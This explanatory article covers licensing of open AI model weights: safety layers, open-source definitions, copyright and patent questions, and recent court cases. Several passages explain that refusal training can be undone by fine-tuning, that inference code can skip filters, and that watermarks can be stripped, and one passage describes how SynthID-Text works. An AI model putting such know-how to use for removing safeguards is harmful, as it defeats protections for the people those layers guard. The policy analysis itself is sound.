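# Licensing AI model weights: reserved rights, use restrictions and the safety layers released with them

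## Open weights, model cards, safety layers and licences

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training, and they determine how it turns an input into an output. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish them for anyone to download, usually with a licence that sets out what the downloader may do with them. Some licences permit nearly everything, while others forbid particular uses, require large companies to negotiate a separate agreement, or penalise a user who removes the model's safety features.

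Hugging Face, the main website where developers post models, hosts more than two million of them. About 200 account for nearly half of all downloads, according to *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, a 2026 article by the Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software. The licence terms on a few hundred models therefore cover a large share of what people run.

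### What a release contains

A model begins as an architecture, a fixed arrangement of calculations with blanks where the numbers go. Training fills in the blanks, often billions of them, by adjusting each number a little at a time to improve the outputs. These numbers, called weights, are saved in one or more large files. To run the model, a user also needs inference code, the software that loads the weights into the architecture and performs the calculations.

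A typical release consists of the weight files, some code and configuration, a model card and a licence file. It usually leaves out the training data and the code used to prepare the data and train the model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a paper from a Brussels think tank, criticises developers for often calling a release "open" when they have shared only the weights.

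A model card describes how a model was made, what it can do, and its limits and risks. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), released with two open-weight models, is a fairly full example. OpenAI expected that some people would try to make the models dangerous by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on new examples. It therefore fine-tuned the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, in this way itself, for biology and chemistry and for cyberattack, and kept the resulting versions private. Its internal safety group concluded that even these versions did not reach "High" capability, a level in the company's risk framework. OpenAI also ran its biology tests on other developers' open models and found that, on most of the tests, at least one of those models already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b.

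A model card provides evidence about a model but grants no permission to use it. Anyone checking whether a planned use is allowed has to read the licence file.

### Downloading a model and using one on a server

Most people use AI models without holding the weights. They send a request to the developer's servers, often through an API (an interface that lets one program call another), and receive an answer. The developer can log the request, refuse it or close the account. It can also see attempts to change the model. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) gives the example of an API owner who inspects the data a customer submits for fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists blocking safeguards and monitoring among the company's controls.

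When users download a model and run it on hardware they choose, the developer cannot see what they do with it and has no account to close. Nor can it recall the files, since anyone may have copied them. *Unlocking the Weights*, a guide for companies from the law firm Cooley, explains that the company running the model takes over access controls, usage monitoring, content safeguards and the repair of security flaws. A hosting firm can also run an open-weight model for its customers. The host can then monitor users and cut them off, though the original developer still cannot.

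A developer that serves its own model can stop a user without going to court. Once it publishes the weights, it can rely only on the safeguards it trained into them and on the licence. Özcan and colleagues doubt that the licence can do much, and point to allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used in Chinese military work although the licence expressly forbade it.

### Where a safety layer sits

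A safety layer is any component meant to prevent harmful use or output. It can be built into the weights, placed beside the model or applied to the output. Its location determines whether people who download the weights receive it and how hard it is to remove.

Developers build safety into a model's weights by filtering the training data, so that the model never learns certain things, or by training the model to refuse unsafe requests. OpenAI did both with gpt-oss. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), the company reused the filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material that it had built for GPT-4o, an earlier model. It also cut the share of several biology datasets by about half, and afterwards trained the model to refuse unsafe requests. Every copy of the model includes the effects of both measures, because those effects exist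 only in the weights.

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is harder to undo than refusal training, which tends to leave the underlying knowledge in the model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, quote an earlier finding that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's capabilities, and that a little more fine-tuning can restore the hidden ones. Filtering leaves less to restore. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cites recent studies in which models trained on filtered data resisted hostile fine-tuning far more strongly than models whose safeguards were added after training, with no loss of performance on unrelated tasks. But a filtered model can still use dangerous information that a user supplies, for instance through a search tool. Researchers also do not yet know which training texts produce which capabilities,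 so they cannot be sure what to filter.

A filter or a guard model can run alongside the main model. A guard model is a separate model that checks inputs or outputs against a policy. When the main model runs on the developer's own servers, every request has to pass through this safety layer. When users download the main model, the developer may publish the guard model as separate files or withhold it, but either way users decide whether to run one. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* points out that anyone with the technical background can write inference code that skips the filters. That is easier than fine-tuning a model to add dangerous abilities, which takes a suitable dataset, computing power and expertise.

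A provenance mark, such as a watermark, is a signal in the output text or image that identifies it as the work of a model. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), these marks cannot prevent misuse and skilled attackers often get around them, but they make output less anonymous by linking it to its source. Users cannot stop the developer's server from adding a mark, but if the inference code adds it, anyone who runs the model at home can delete that step, as they can with a filter. Only a mark that the developer has trained into the weights comes with them automatically, and fine-tuning may weaken it.

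### A split release: gpt-oss-safeguard

A developer can also publish one part of a safety layer and withhold the rest. OpenAI did so in October 2025 with gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of guard models fine-tuned from the two gpt-oss models. It released them under Apache 2.0, a permissive open-source licence, meaning one that imposes few duties beyond keeping notices (OpenAI, *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025).

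A conventional safety classifier learns from thousands of examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe. It has to infer the policy from those labels, so changing the policy requires retraining. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models take a written policy from the user along with the content to judge, and return a verdict with the reasoning behind it. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends that the policy include instructions, definitions, criteria and a few borderline examples, ideally within 400 to 600 tokens (word fragments). The guide contrasts these models with guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, whose policies are built in.

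In one internal test, both models beat gpt-5-thinking, one of OpenAI's main reasoning models at the time. The test counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference labels under several policies together. On ToxicChat, a public test set of chatbot queries, both models scored slightly below gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI also concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better, and that its reasoning approach is too slow and expensive to run on all of a large platform's content.

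OpenAI did not release the system it uses itself. The public models are an open version of an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which the company trained by rewarding agreement with human experts. Hugging Face's *Toward Community-Governed Safety* (2025), a largely approving article published a few days after the release, noted that the tools were open but the policies and examples behind OpenAI's own safety systems were not. In March 2026, OpenAI released six policies for protecting teenagers, on subjects such as graphic violence, dangerous challenges and age-restricted goods. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) states that these do not reflect the full extent of its internal policies or safeguards.

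An outsider can therefore run and study the same kind of judge as OpenAI, but cannot check whether OpenAI itself would allow a given message. The Apache licence covers what OpenAI published. The company protects the rest by not publishing it, rather than through any licence term.

### Open weight and open source

OpenAI's user guide calls gpt-oss-safeguard "an open source model with open weights". The two terms mean different things. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, whatever the licence terms and whether or not the developer releases the training data and code. "Open source" describes what users are permitted to do and, for AI, also what the developer releases.

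In software, an open-source licence lets anyone use, study, change and share the work for any purpose. The Open Source Initiative applied these four freedoms to AI in its 2024 Open Source AI Definition, version 1.0. The definition adds that users must receive what they need to modify the system: the weights, the complete code for training and running it, and information about the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The data may stay private where the law prevents sharing, as with medical records. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* lists Pythia and OLMo, two research models from nonprofits, among the models that passed a trial of the definition. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral did not pass.

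The extra materials matter to people who study models. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) describes an experiment that required more than the weights, in which researchers inserted new facts into OLMo's training data and watched the model memorise and forget them.

An open-source licence on the weights is not enough to make a model open-source AI under the Open Source Initiative's definition. Half of the ten most-used open models in a 2026 Mozilla report carry a licence the Initiative has approved, but the Initiative notes that this does not mean they meet its AI definition. Other downloadable models have licences that are not open source. The Initiative's *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* objects that the terms of Llama 3.x discriminate against some users and restrict fields of endeavour.

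That last objection rests on a rule that is a problem for anyone who wants to write safety restrictions into a licence. Point 6 of the Open Source Definition, the older text for software, says that a licence must not restrict anyone from using the program in a specific field of endeavour. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) explains that the main aim was to stop licences from excluding commercial users. But the wording is much wider, and one of its two examples of a forbidden restriction is a ban on use in genetic research. A licence that bans weapons design or mass surveillance therefore breaks the rule too. A licence may not even make compliance with export controls a term, although the notes to point 5 allow it to warn users about them.

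On safety, the Initiative says that its definition doesn't stop developers from acting responsibly, and that the responsible use of AI, including regulation, is a separate conversation. This position is consistent if laws restrain harmful uses. A developer who thinks the laws are missing or too slow has to choose between restricting use in the licence and calling the model open source.

The conflict, however, is only over licence terms. Filtered data, trained refusals and an optional guard model are all compatible with an open-source licence. The conflict arises when the licence requires the downloader to keep them, because the AI definition protects the freedom to modify a system "for any purpose, including to change its output". In 2026 the Initiative began a series of meetings on the definition's future, the *Open Source AI Salons* (2026).

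### Licence, contract, policy and notice

The file that developers label "licence" often does several legal jobs at once, and it helps to keep them apart.

A licence, strictly speaking, is a right holder's permission to do something the holder could otherwise use that right to stop, such as copying. It depends on that right, usually a copyright or a patent, and a user who goes beyond the permission infringes the right. It is unsettled whether any such right exists in weights. The Initiative therefore asks for approved "terms" for weights and approved "licenses" for code, and takes no position on whether copyright covers weights.

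A contract gets its force from the parties' agreement, which is why some download pages make the user tick a box first. The Open Source Definition does not let a licence depend on this step, since software also spreads through mirrors and other channels where users cannot tick a box. Weights spread in the same way, and a person who gets a copy from a third party may never have agreed to anything with the developer.

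A policy is a list of rules that a developer writes on its own, such as an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses. The developer can enforce it through a licence or contract that incorporates it, or by refusing service. It can therefore close an API customer's account for breaking the policy, but cannot enforce the same policy against someone who downloaded the weights under a licence that does not incorporate it.

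A notice informs the reader of a fact or a claim. Examples include a copyright line, the words "all rights reserved" and a warning in a model card. A notice creates no right by itself. It has force only if a law attaches consequences to knowing the information in it, or if a licence requires people to keep the notice. Apache 2.0, for example, requires anyone who passes on the source form of the work to keep its copyright notices in place.

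## Reserving all rights in a downloadable model

"All rights reserved" means the owner of a work gives nobody permission to use it in the ways copyright restricts. The phrase comes from the Buenos Aires Convention of 1910, which protected an author in other American countries only if the work carried a statement reserving the rights. Copyright now arises automatically in almost every country, so a model with no licence is as fully reserved as one that carries the phrase.

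The phrase "All rights reserved" often appears next to a generous grant of rights. Many copies of the BSD licence, a permissive software licence, begin with a copyright line and this phrase, then let the reader do nearly anything with the software. In such a file, the phrase reserves only the rights that the licence does not grant.

Even if the developer grants no rights, people who download a model still have some freedom. Copyright restricts only particular acts, mainly copying, adapting and distributing a work and communicating it to the public, so it does not stop anyone from reading a model card or reporting the scores in it. Statutes also excuse some copying that would otherwise infringe, for example as fair use in the United States or under the European Union's exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. The website that hosts the files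 may also have required the uploader to let visitors do more. The developer can restrict other uses only if it has rights in the model to reserve.

### The card and the code

Copyright protects a model card like any other technical document. It covers the wording but not the facts, so anyone may repeat a benchmark score or a list of training languages. In the United States, it also covers only the text that people wrote. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025), a law review article, describes the US Copyright Office's rule for works that include AI-generated text. The author can claim the human-written parts and the work as a whole, but must disclaim the rest. A developer that had a language model draft its card may therefore own little of the text.

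Henderson and Lemley think the inference code is the part of a release most likely to have copyright protection, but they doubt that this gives the developer much control. The code is fairly simple, and many programs can load the same weights, so a user who dislikes the terms on the developer's code can use another program. If a developer made its weights unreadable to other programs, rivals could work out the format and write compatible software. Henderson and Lemley think fair use would allow this after the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Google v. Oracle*.

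Control over the model therefore depends on the weights, where the developer's claim is weakest.

### Whether US copyright covers weights

Henderson and Lemley argue that weights probably fall outside US copyright because no human authored them and because they are functional. Either reason alone would rule out copyright if a court accepted it.

The Copyright Office asks whether a person had creative control over a work and "actually formed" its elements of authorship. It refuses to register an image that a machine produced from a text prompt alone. The courts also required a human author in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a case about a picture whose owner named his AI system as its creator. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026, which left that requirement in place (Mills, 2026, *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*). Henderson and Lemley extend the reasoning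 from a model's outputs to its weights. The developer picks the data and the training method, but an automated process then sets billions of numbers, and nobody chooses any one of them. The Office compares a prompt to the instructions a customer gives a commissioned artist. Henderson and Lemley argue that a developer's training choices resemble those instructions and may be even further removed from the result.

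Developers do make choices, though, some of them creative, when they select and filter data, write sample answers for fine-tuning, and adjust the model until it behaves as they want. A photographer does not choose every speck of a picture either, yet the Supreme Court upheld copyright in a posed portrait of Oscar Wilde in *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884). The comparison holds only partly, because Sarony's choices of pose, costume and light are visible in the photograph, while a developer's choices show in the model's behavior and hardly at all in its weights. *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?*, an article on Wolters Kluwer's legal blog, notes that the outcome of training is very often unpredictable and uninterpretable.

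Henderson and Lemley give the example of researchers who want a model to hold particular political views. The researchers collect texts that express those views and train the model until its outputs match them, but the training process still determines the values of the weights. Henderson and Lemley concede that researchers can now edit some behaviours precisely, though such edits affect only a small part of what a model does.

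Compiled software is a harder comparison for Henderson and Lemley. A compiler turns the source code a programmer writes into object code, a string of ones and zeros that no one wrote directly and hardly anyone can read. Copying object code still infringes copyright, as a federal appeals court held in *Apple v. Franklin* in 1983. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is mostly a translation of something a person wrote, so the programmer's expression survives in it. Weights have no such original. People write the training code, but the weights are not a translation of it, and the same code run on different data produces a different model.

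The argument that weights are too functional for copyright starts with section 102(b) of the US Copyright Act, which denies protection to any procedure, process, system or method of operation, whatever form it takes. Weights determine which calculations a computer performs on an input, and courts have long refused to protect the purely functional parts of software. In those cases, the copiers generally took one functional element, such as an interface, and wrote the rest themselves, whereas someone who downloads a model copies the whole file. Henderson and Lemley acknowledge this difference, but reply that a weight file, unlike a whole program, contains no programmer's expression.

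A developer could also reply that a model's function does not dictate its weights. Two training runs that start from different random values end with different weights and much the same behaviour, so countless sets of weights can perform the same function. This is a good answer to the claim that the weights could not have been otherwise, but the selection among those possibilities was made by chance rather than by a person. The argument from function is therefore much weaker without the argument about authorship, and a court that found a human author in the training process might well reject both.

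A developer might instead claim copyright in the selection of training data. US copyright protects a compilation, such as an anthology, if someone chose or arranged the contents with some creativity, even if that person owns none of them. Henderson and Lemley are also sceptical of this claim. Most large training sets begin with an automated scrape of the web, and taking everything available is not a creative selection. Deliberate filtering might qualify, but the copyright would then cover the dataset. A copy of the weights would infringe it only if the weights were substantially similar to the dataset, which they rarely are.

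One way around this is for a developer to write its own texts and train the model until it memorises them, so that every copy of the weights includes a copy of the texts. Henderson and Lemley think it unlikely that any developer would argue in court that weights contain copies of memorised texts, because copyright owners are making the same argument against AI companies about their own works.

They conclude only that weights are "likely to be unprotectable in most cases". Meta has acted on the opposite assumption. In March 2023 it sent takedown notices to have unofficial copies of its Llama model removed from the web, using a procedure that the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act provides for copyright owners. It gave up as the copies multiplied and some recipients contested the notices, so no court ruled on whether Meta had a copyright to enforce.

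### The United Kingdom and the European Union

Developers have a stronger claim to authorship under British law. Under section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the author of a computer-generated literary, dramatic, musical or artistic work is the person who makes the arrangements necessary to create it. The Act defines "computer-generated" to mean that the work has no human author, and protects such works for 50 years. A company that plans, pays for and carries out a training run appears to qualify as the author under section 9(3).

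The weights would still have to count as a literary work, a category that includes tables and computer programs, and they would have to be original. British courts used to require only skill, labour and judgment for originality. In *THJ Systems v Sheridan* (2023) the Court of Appeal applied a stricter test, under which a work must be its author's own intellectual creation, the result of free and creative choices. It is hard to see how a work with no human author could pass that test. The rule on computer-generated works may not last, because the UK government proposed in March 2026 to remove it.

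EU copyright law has no special rule for computer-generated works, which must meet the same test of intellectual creation as any other work. Wolters Kluwer's article treats the functional nature of weights as the hardest obstacle to protecting them. Each weight is a simple instruction that can only take the form of a number, and the Court of Justice held in *BSA* (2010) that expression dictated by technical function is not original.

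The EU also has a separate database right that requires no creativity. Directive 96/9 grants it to anyone who invests substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting a database's contents. For 15 years, the maker can stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of those contents. The blog article argues that weights could qualify.

A database, for this purpose, is a systematic collection of independent items that a user can retrieve one by one. Software can look up any number in a weight file, although a single weight means nothing to a human reader. The article relies on *Verlag Esterbauer* (2015), in which the Court of Justice accepted that a topographical map can be a database and judged the value of the extracted material by its use to anyone interested in it. The analogy to weights is weak, because nobody has much use for one weight out of billions, whereas a cyclist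 can use a single path from a map.

Investment is a bigger difficulty. In *British Horseracing Board v William Hill* (2004), the Court counted only resources spent on finding and collecting existing material, not on creating it. Training is expensive, but it creates the weights. The article offers two replies. The first is that the numbers already existed in the training data and training merely collects and organises them. The same argument would apply to a football fixture list, since its dates and team names existed before the list did, but the Court treated fixture lists as created material. The second reply is that training structures the data methodically, which would count as investment in presenting it. This is more plausible, but it treats weights as a rearranged form of the training data, which developers deny when copyright owners sue them.

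If a court accepted the claim, a fine-tuned model that retained a substantial part of the original weights would count as reuse, and retraining might start a new 15-year term. But only people and companies based in the EU can hold the right, so a French developer such as Mistral could try to claim it, while American and Chinese developers could not.

### Publication and trade secrets

A developer that keeps its weights private has less need of copyright, because trade-secret law can protect them. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act and the EU's trade secrets directive, both of 2016, similarly define a trade secret as information that has economic value because others do not know it, and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Weights that anyone can download meet neither requirement. The US Supreme Court stated in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that someone who discloses a secret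 to people with no duty of confidence loses the property right in it. Marking the file "all rights reserved" does not help, because a notice against copying does not oblige anyone to keep the file confidential.

The developer loses secrecy only in what it publishes. The training data, the training code and any unreleased versions can remain secret. OpenAI, for example, kept its internal moderation policies secret when it released gpt-oss-safeguard. Outsiders may still study the published weights for clues about the rest, because both laws generally allow people to learn a secret by reverse engineering a product they lawfully hold.

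If model weights leak, someone who knows that the file came from a breach of confidence can be liable for using it. In practice, that protection weakens as the file spreads and the secret becomes common knowledge. After a deliberate release, the developer has to rely instead on copyright, the EU database right, a patent if it holds one, or a contract with the person who downloads the files.

### Other people's works inside the weights

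Whether a developer owns its weights is a separate question from whether they contain copies of other people's copyrighted works. A photocopy of a novel, for example, can infringe the novelist's copyright even though the photocopy has no author of its own. Courts in London and Munich have issued conflicting rulings on copies inside weights.

*Getty Images v Stability AI* concerned Stable Diffusion, an image model with downloadable weights. Getty, a picture agency, dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in the UK. It argued instead that the model itself was an infringing copy that Stability had imported into the UK. In November 2025 the High Court accepted that something intangible, such as a set of weights, could in principle be an infringing copy. But the judge held that such a copy must contain the work or have once contained it, and found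 that the weights did not store Getty's pictures. Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

A week after the High Court's judgment, a Munich court took a different view in a case against OpenAI brought by GEMA, which manages rights for composers, lyricists and music publishers. According to RAUE (2026), the law firm that represented GEMA in its next case, the court held that a model's memorisation of song lyrics can amount to reproduction.

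That next case was *GEMA v Suno*, about a music generator. The judgment of the Munich Regional Court I (2026), dated 31 July, describes how GEMA tested for memorised songs. Its staff and lawyers entered the title and lyrics of a well-known song and a style, such as "70s, Disco" for "Daddy Cool", but no melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. So if the melody of "Daddy Cool" came back, it is hard to explain where it came from except the model. Some songs took many attempts. GEMA entered the same prompt 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht", a German pop hit, but only four times for "Mambo No. 5".

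Suno argued that its weights reflected only mathematical patterns, and that the output resembled the songs because of GEMA's repeated prompting. The court rejected both arguments. The prompts were simple and open-ended, so the model determined the substance of the output, according to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026). The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which discards some detail but still holds a recognisable copy. The court also held that the exception for text and data mining does not cover copies that remain in the model, according to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*. The order forbids Suno to reproduce the songs in Germany "by storing parameters or other data structures"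 in a model, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

The Freelance, a journalists' union newsletter, describes the decision as directly contradicting Getty. The two courts do disagree about what weights are, but the decisions also differ partly because the claimants set out to prove different things. Getty argued that copying while the model was being made was enough. GEMA tried to show that the finished model still contained copies, and it had outputs to support this.

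Both Munich rulings could still be overturned. The OpenAI decision was under appeal in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026), and Reed Smith noted on the day of the Suno judgment that Suno could still appeal. The EU's highest court may not settle the matter soon. In *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian publisher's case about the Gemini chatbot, the court's adviser, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, recommended in November 2026 that it decline to answer the questions about training. According to the CJEU's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), there was no evidence that Google had trained on the publisher's articles, and Szpunar does not consider training an "online use" of press publications. He nonetheless discusses training at length in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), and examines the finished model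 separately from the copying done to make it.

Even a generous licence may therefore not give people who download weights all the permissions they need. A model developer can grant only the permissions it has the right to give, so it cannot permit anyone to copy a song it does not own. If the Munich court is right, a company that puts a model containing "Daddy Cool" on a German server copies the song, whether the developer reserved all rights or chose the MIT licence. The MIT licence disclaims any warranty of non-infringement.

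The same reasoning could help developers who want to own their weights. If weights can contain a copy of a memorised song, they can also contain a copy of a text that the developer wrote, which would give the developer something to license. To argue this, the developer would have to concede that weights can contain copies of memorised works, which would help the copyright holders suing it.

### A public repository that reserves everything

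One public repository on Hugging Face has a 964-byte licence file that reserves all rights for the authors and forbids anyone to distribute the weights, directly or indirectly, without their explicit consent. It restricts the weights to research. It also forbids distributing harmful content made with them, including the kinds described in the "Misuse and Malicious Use" section of the model card, which makes that section part of the terms. The rest is a warranty disclaimer that closely follows the one in the MIT licence.

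The file grants no express permission. But the authors posted the weights publicly and said they were providing them for research, which makes sense only if researchers may download and run them. A court would probably infer that much permission. The ban on redistribution is clear, but copyright law supports it only if the authors have a right that redistribution would infringe. They have copyright in the model card and probably in any code. If Henderson and Lemley are correct, the authors have none in the weights under US law, and would need to show that the person who passed on the weights had agreed to a contract.

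The uploader also agreed to the site's terms, which complicate the reservation. Under Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022), anyone who makes a repository public grants every user a perpetual, irrevocable, free licence to use, reproduce, distribute and adapt its contents "through our Services and functionalities". A user is any person or organisation that accesses the site. The contents include data and software, and the terms define a model as including its weights. The terms took effect on 15 September 2022, and ConductAtlas, a service that monitors such documents, found the licence clause unchanged in May 2026.

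On its own, this clause would override much of the reservation, though only on the site. Downloading is one of the site's functions, so a visitor may download the files. Copying the repository to another account on the site, or running the model on Hugging Face's servers where that is possible, also seems to be use "through" the services. It is less clear whether the clause covers running the model on one's own computer. The clause does not cover posting the files on another website.

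Other clauses favour the authors. Content with notice of a "reasonable and customary license" is meant to stay under that licence when people access, distribute or use it. The terms' only example is an open-source licence, and a notice that the authors wrote themselves and that grants nothing may not count as customary. Another clause makes every download subject to "these Terms and/or the terms accompanying such Content", with no rule for conflicts between the two. A cautious visitor to this repository could view the files, download them and use them for research, but would not pass on the weights, even within the site.

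The user licence is also valid only if the uploader had the right to grant it. Hugging Face requires users to promise that they own or control what they post, but someone who uploads another party's weights without permission cannot license them. The owner can send the company a copyright complaint, and the company may remove any content at its discretion. After a removal, users keep the licences they already hold but lose the service through which they could exercise them.

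### Permissive labels without a licence text

A developer may also reserve rights by accident. Hugging Face lets developers name a licence in a model card's metadata (Hugging Face, *Licenses*), and many do so without including the licence text. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) argue in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* that such a label may leave people who reuse the model without valid permission.

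They began with all 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face on 8 August 2025 and kept those with at least one "like", plus the models these were derived from. They then traced which datasets had gone into each model and which software projects on GitHub loaded it. To exclude projects that only mentioned a model's name, they analysed the structure of the code to find commands that load models. This produced 124,278 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. In 28,724 of them, all three parts were labelled with a permissive licence (MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD-3-Clause).

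The team used a licence scanner to check these permissive chains for the full licence text (at least a 90% match) and a notice naming a copyright holder.

| Component | Number checked | Full licence text | Copyright notice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

The paper's finding that 95.8% of models lack the licence text therefore applies only to the 4,077 permissively labelled models, not to everything on the site. Large organisations did no better. Of 462 datasets and models from 15 of the most-followed organisations, seven had both the licence text and a notice. Notices also tended to disappear between models and applications. When a model had both, only 121 of 2,104 links to applications preserved its notice.

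The gap between models and applications is too wide to be an artefact of the method. Jewitt and colleagues searched for files by name instead of scanning every file, but a check found that this caught 93.6% of the relevant material. A more serious limit is that only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face have declared training data, and the team could not include a model in a chain without that information. They accept that they cannot tell whether the models they could trace are better or worse documented than the others. As they suggest, the gap between models and applications is probably partly due to the design of the two sites. GitHub projects conventionally keep a licence file in the main folder, while Hugging Face encourages developers to choose a licence as metadata.

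The paper's legal conclusion is less secure than its count. The paper, whose authors say they are not lawyers, argues that reuse without the licence text and notices may fall outside the licence, "effectively reverting the work to default copyright". Permissive licences do attach conditions to redistribution, and someone who strips out an existing notice may infringe copyright. But the situation is different when the developer never included the text. US law does not require a non-exclusive licence to be in writing, and an owner can grant one through conduct. A developer that selects "apache-2.0" from a menu has pointed to a well-known public document, and would have trouble persuading a court that it had reserved all its rights.

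Someone who redistributes such a model can usually fix the defect. Apache 2.0 requires them to give recipients a copy of the licence, which they can get elsewhere, and to keep any notices in the source. MIT is harder to comply with because it requires them to pass on "the above copyright notice", and if there is no notice, they have to guess whose name belongs there. A missing licence text makes it unclear how to comply and harder to prove later what the owner permitted.

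A licence label has no effect if the person who chose it had no rights in the model, for example because they re-uploaded someone else's work under a more generous licence. If a repository has no label and no licence, visitors can rely only on the site's terms and whatever the law allows without permission. That is close to "all rights reserved" for the model card and the code, but copyright may not protect the weights at all.

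## Patents on safety methods and the patent terms of weight licences

A developer that has no copyright in its weights may still hold a patent on something the weights do. A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using, selling or importing an invention in the country that granted it, usually until 20 years after the application. Because a patent covers the method itself, a programmer who independently writes a filter that uses a patented method infringes the patent the first time she runs it, even if she has never heard of the patent. She would not infringe the copyright in a similar filter she had never seen.

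Patents are also harder to get. An inventor has to apply in each country or region, convince an examiner that the invention is new and not obvious, and describe it well enough for a skilled person to build it. The patent ends with numbered claims, which define what it covers. To infringe a claim, a person has to do everything in it, or something very close.

### Why methods are easier to patent than weights

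US law allows patents on processes, machines, manufactured articles and compositions of matter. In *Digitech v. Electronics for Imaging* (2014), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, held that a bare collection of data is none of these. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026 Comparisons* (2026), whose US chapter comes from the law firm Sidley Austin, concludes that a patent on weights alone is unlikely. A developer could try to claim a disk that holds the weights, but a claim that listed the numbers would be worth little because users routinely change them by fine-tuning a model or rounding its weights to fit a smaller computer.

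Filtering, classifying and watermarking are processes that can be separate from a model's weights. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and ordinary software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. SynthID-Text, the watermark that Google uses in its Gemini chatbot, changes only how the software picks. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, a 2024 paper, describes the method. The software combines the last four tokens with a secret key to produce a seed, draws several candidate tokens, and runs a knockout tournament in which scores derived from the seed decide each match. The finished text contains more high-scoring tokens than chance would produce, and anyone with the key can test for this without the model. A patent on such a method could apply to its use with any model.

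Who infringes a method patent depends on when the method is used. A developer carries out a training method once, and people who later run the weights don't repeat it. US law extends some process patents to imported products of the process, but the Federal Circuit limited that rule to physical goods in *Bayer v. Housey* (2003). European process patents also cover the product the process directly yields, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted in 2012 that encoded video data can be such a product, so the argument that a training patent covers the resulting weights is more credible there. A guard model or watermark operates every time someone uses it, so for people who download weights in the United States, a patent on either is a more direct concern than one on refusal training.

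### The US test for machine-learning claims

A process must still pass the test in *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014). A court first asks whether the claim is directed to an abstract idea, such as a mathematical formula or a way of organising information. If so, it asks whether the claim adds an inventive concept that amounts to more than the idea itself.

In *Recentive v. Fox* (April 2025), the Federal Circuit applied the test to patents on using machine learning to schedule live events and plan television broadcasts. It held that applying generic machine learning to a new field, without improving the machine learning, is not enough for patent eligibility. Cleary Gottlieb's *Recentive Analytics, Inc. v. Fox Corp* (2025) says the court had not decided this question before. Recentive asked the Supreme Court to review what it called a categorical exclusion. IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Scraps Recentive’s Petition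 Seeking Clarity on Eligibility for Machine Learning Claims* (December 2025) reports that the Supreme Court declined.

Later cases have gone the same way. In February 2026, the Federal Circuit upheld a ruling against a machine-learning patent that a university had asserted over Amazon's Echo devices. The trial judge had found that the patent described a desired result rather than a specific solution, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Keeps Defense Win in AI Patent Case at Federal Circuit* (2026). The patents in *Dental Monitoring v. Align*, decided in July 2026, covered software closer to a safety classifier, which examined patients' photographs to check their teeth and orthodontic aligners. Sterne Kessler's *Incident to the Very Nature of Machine Learning* explains that the owner relied partly on a requirement to train the network on more than 1,000 labelled dental images, which the court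 treated as conventional. The patents also listed suitable off-the-shelf networks. The decision does not bind later panels, but a claim to training a standard network on labelled harmful prompts and blocking whatever it flags would have much the same weakness.

The US Patent and Trademark Office has become more open to patents on training methods. In September 2025, one of its panels decided *Ex parte Desjardins*, which the office made precedential in November. The case concerned a way to train a model on a new task while protecting what it had learned from earlier ones. The panel agreed that the claims involved mathematics, but found that they improved how the model works, because training on new tasks otherwise tends to erase old abilities. An applicant could make a similar argument for a fine-tuning method that adds a skill while preserving a model's refusals.

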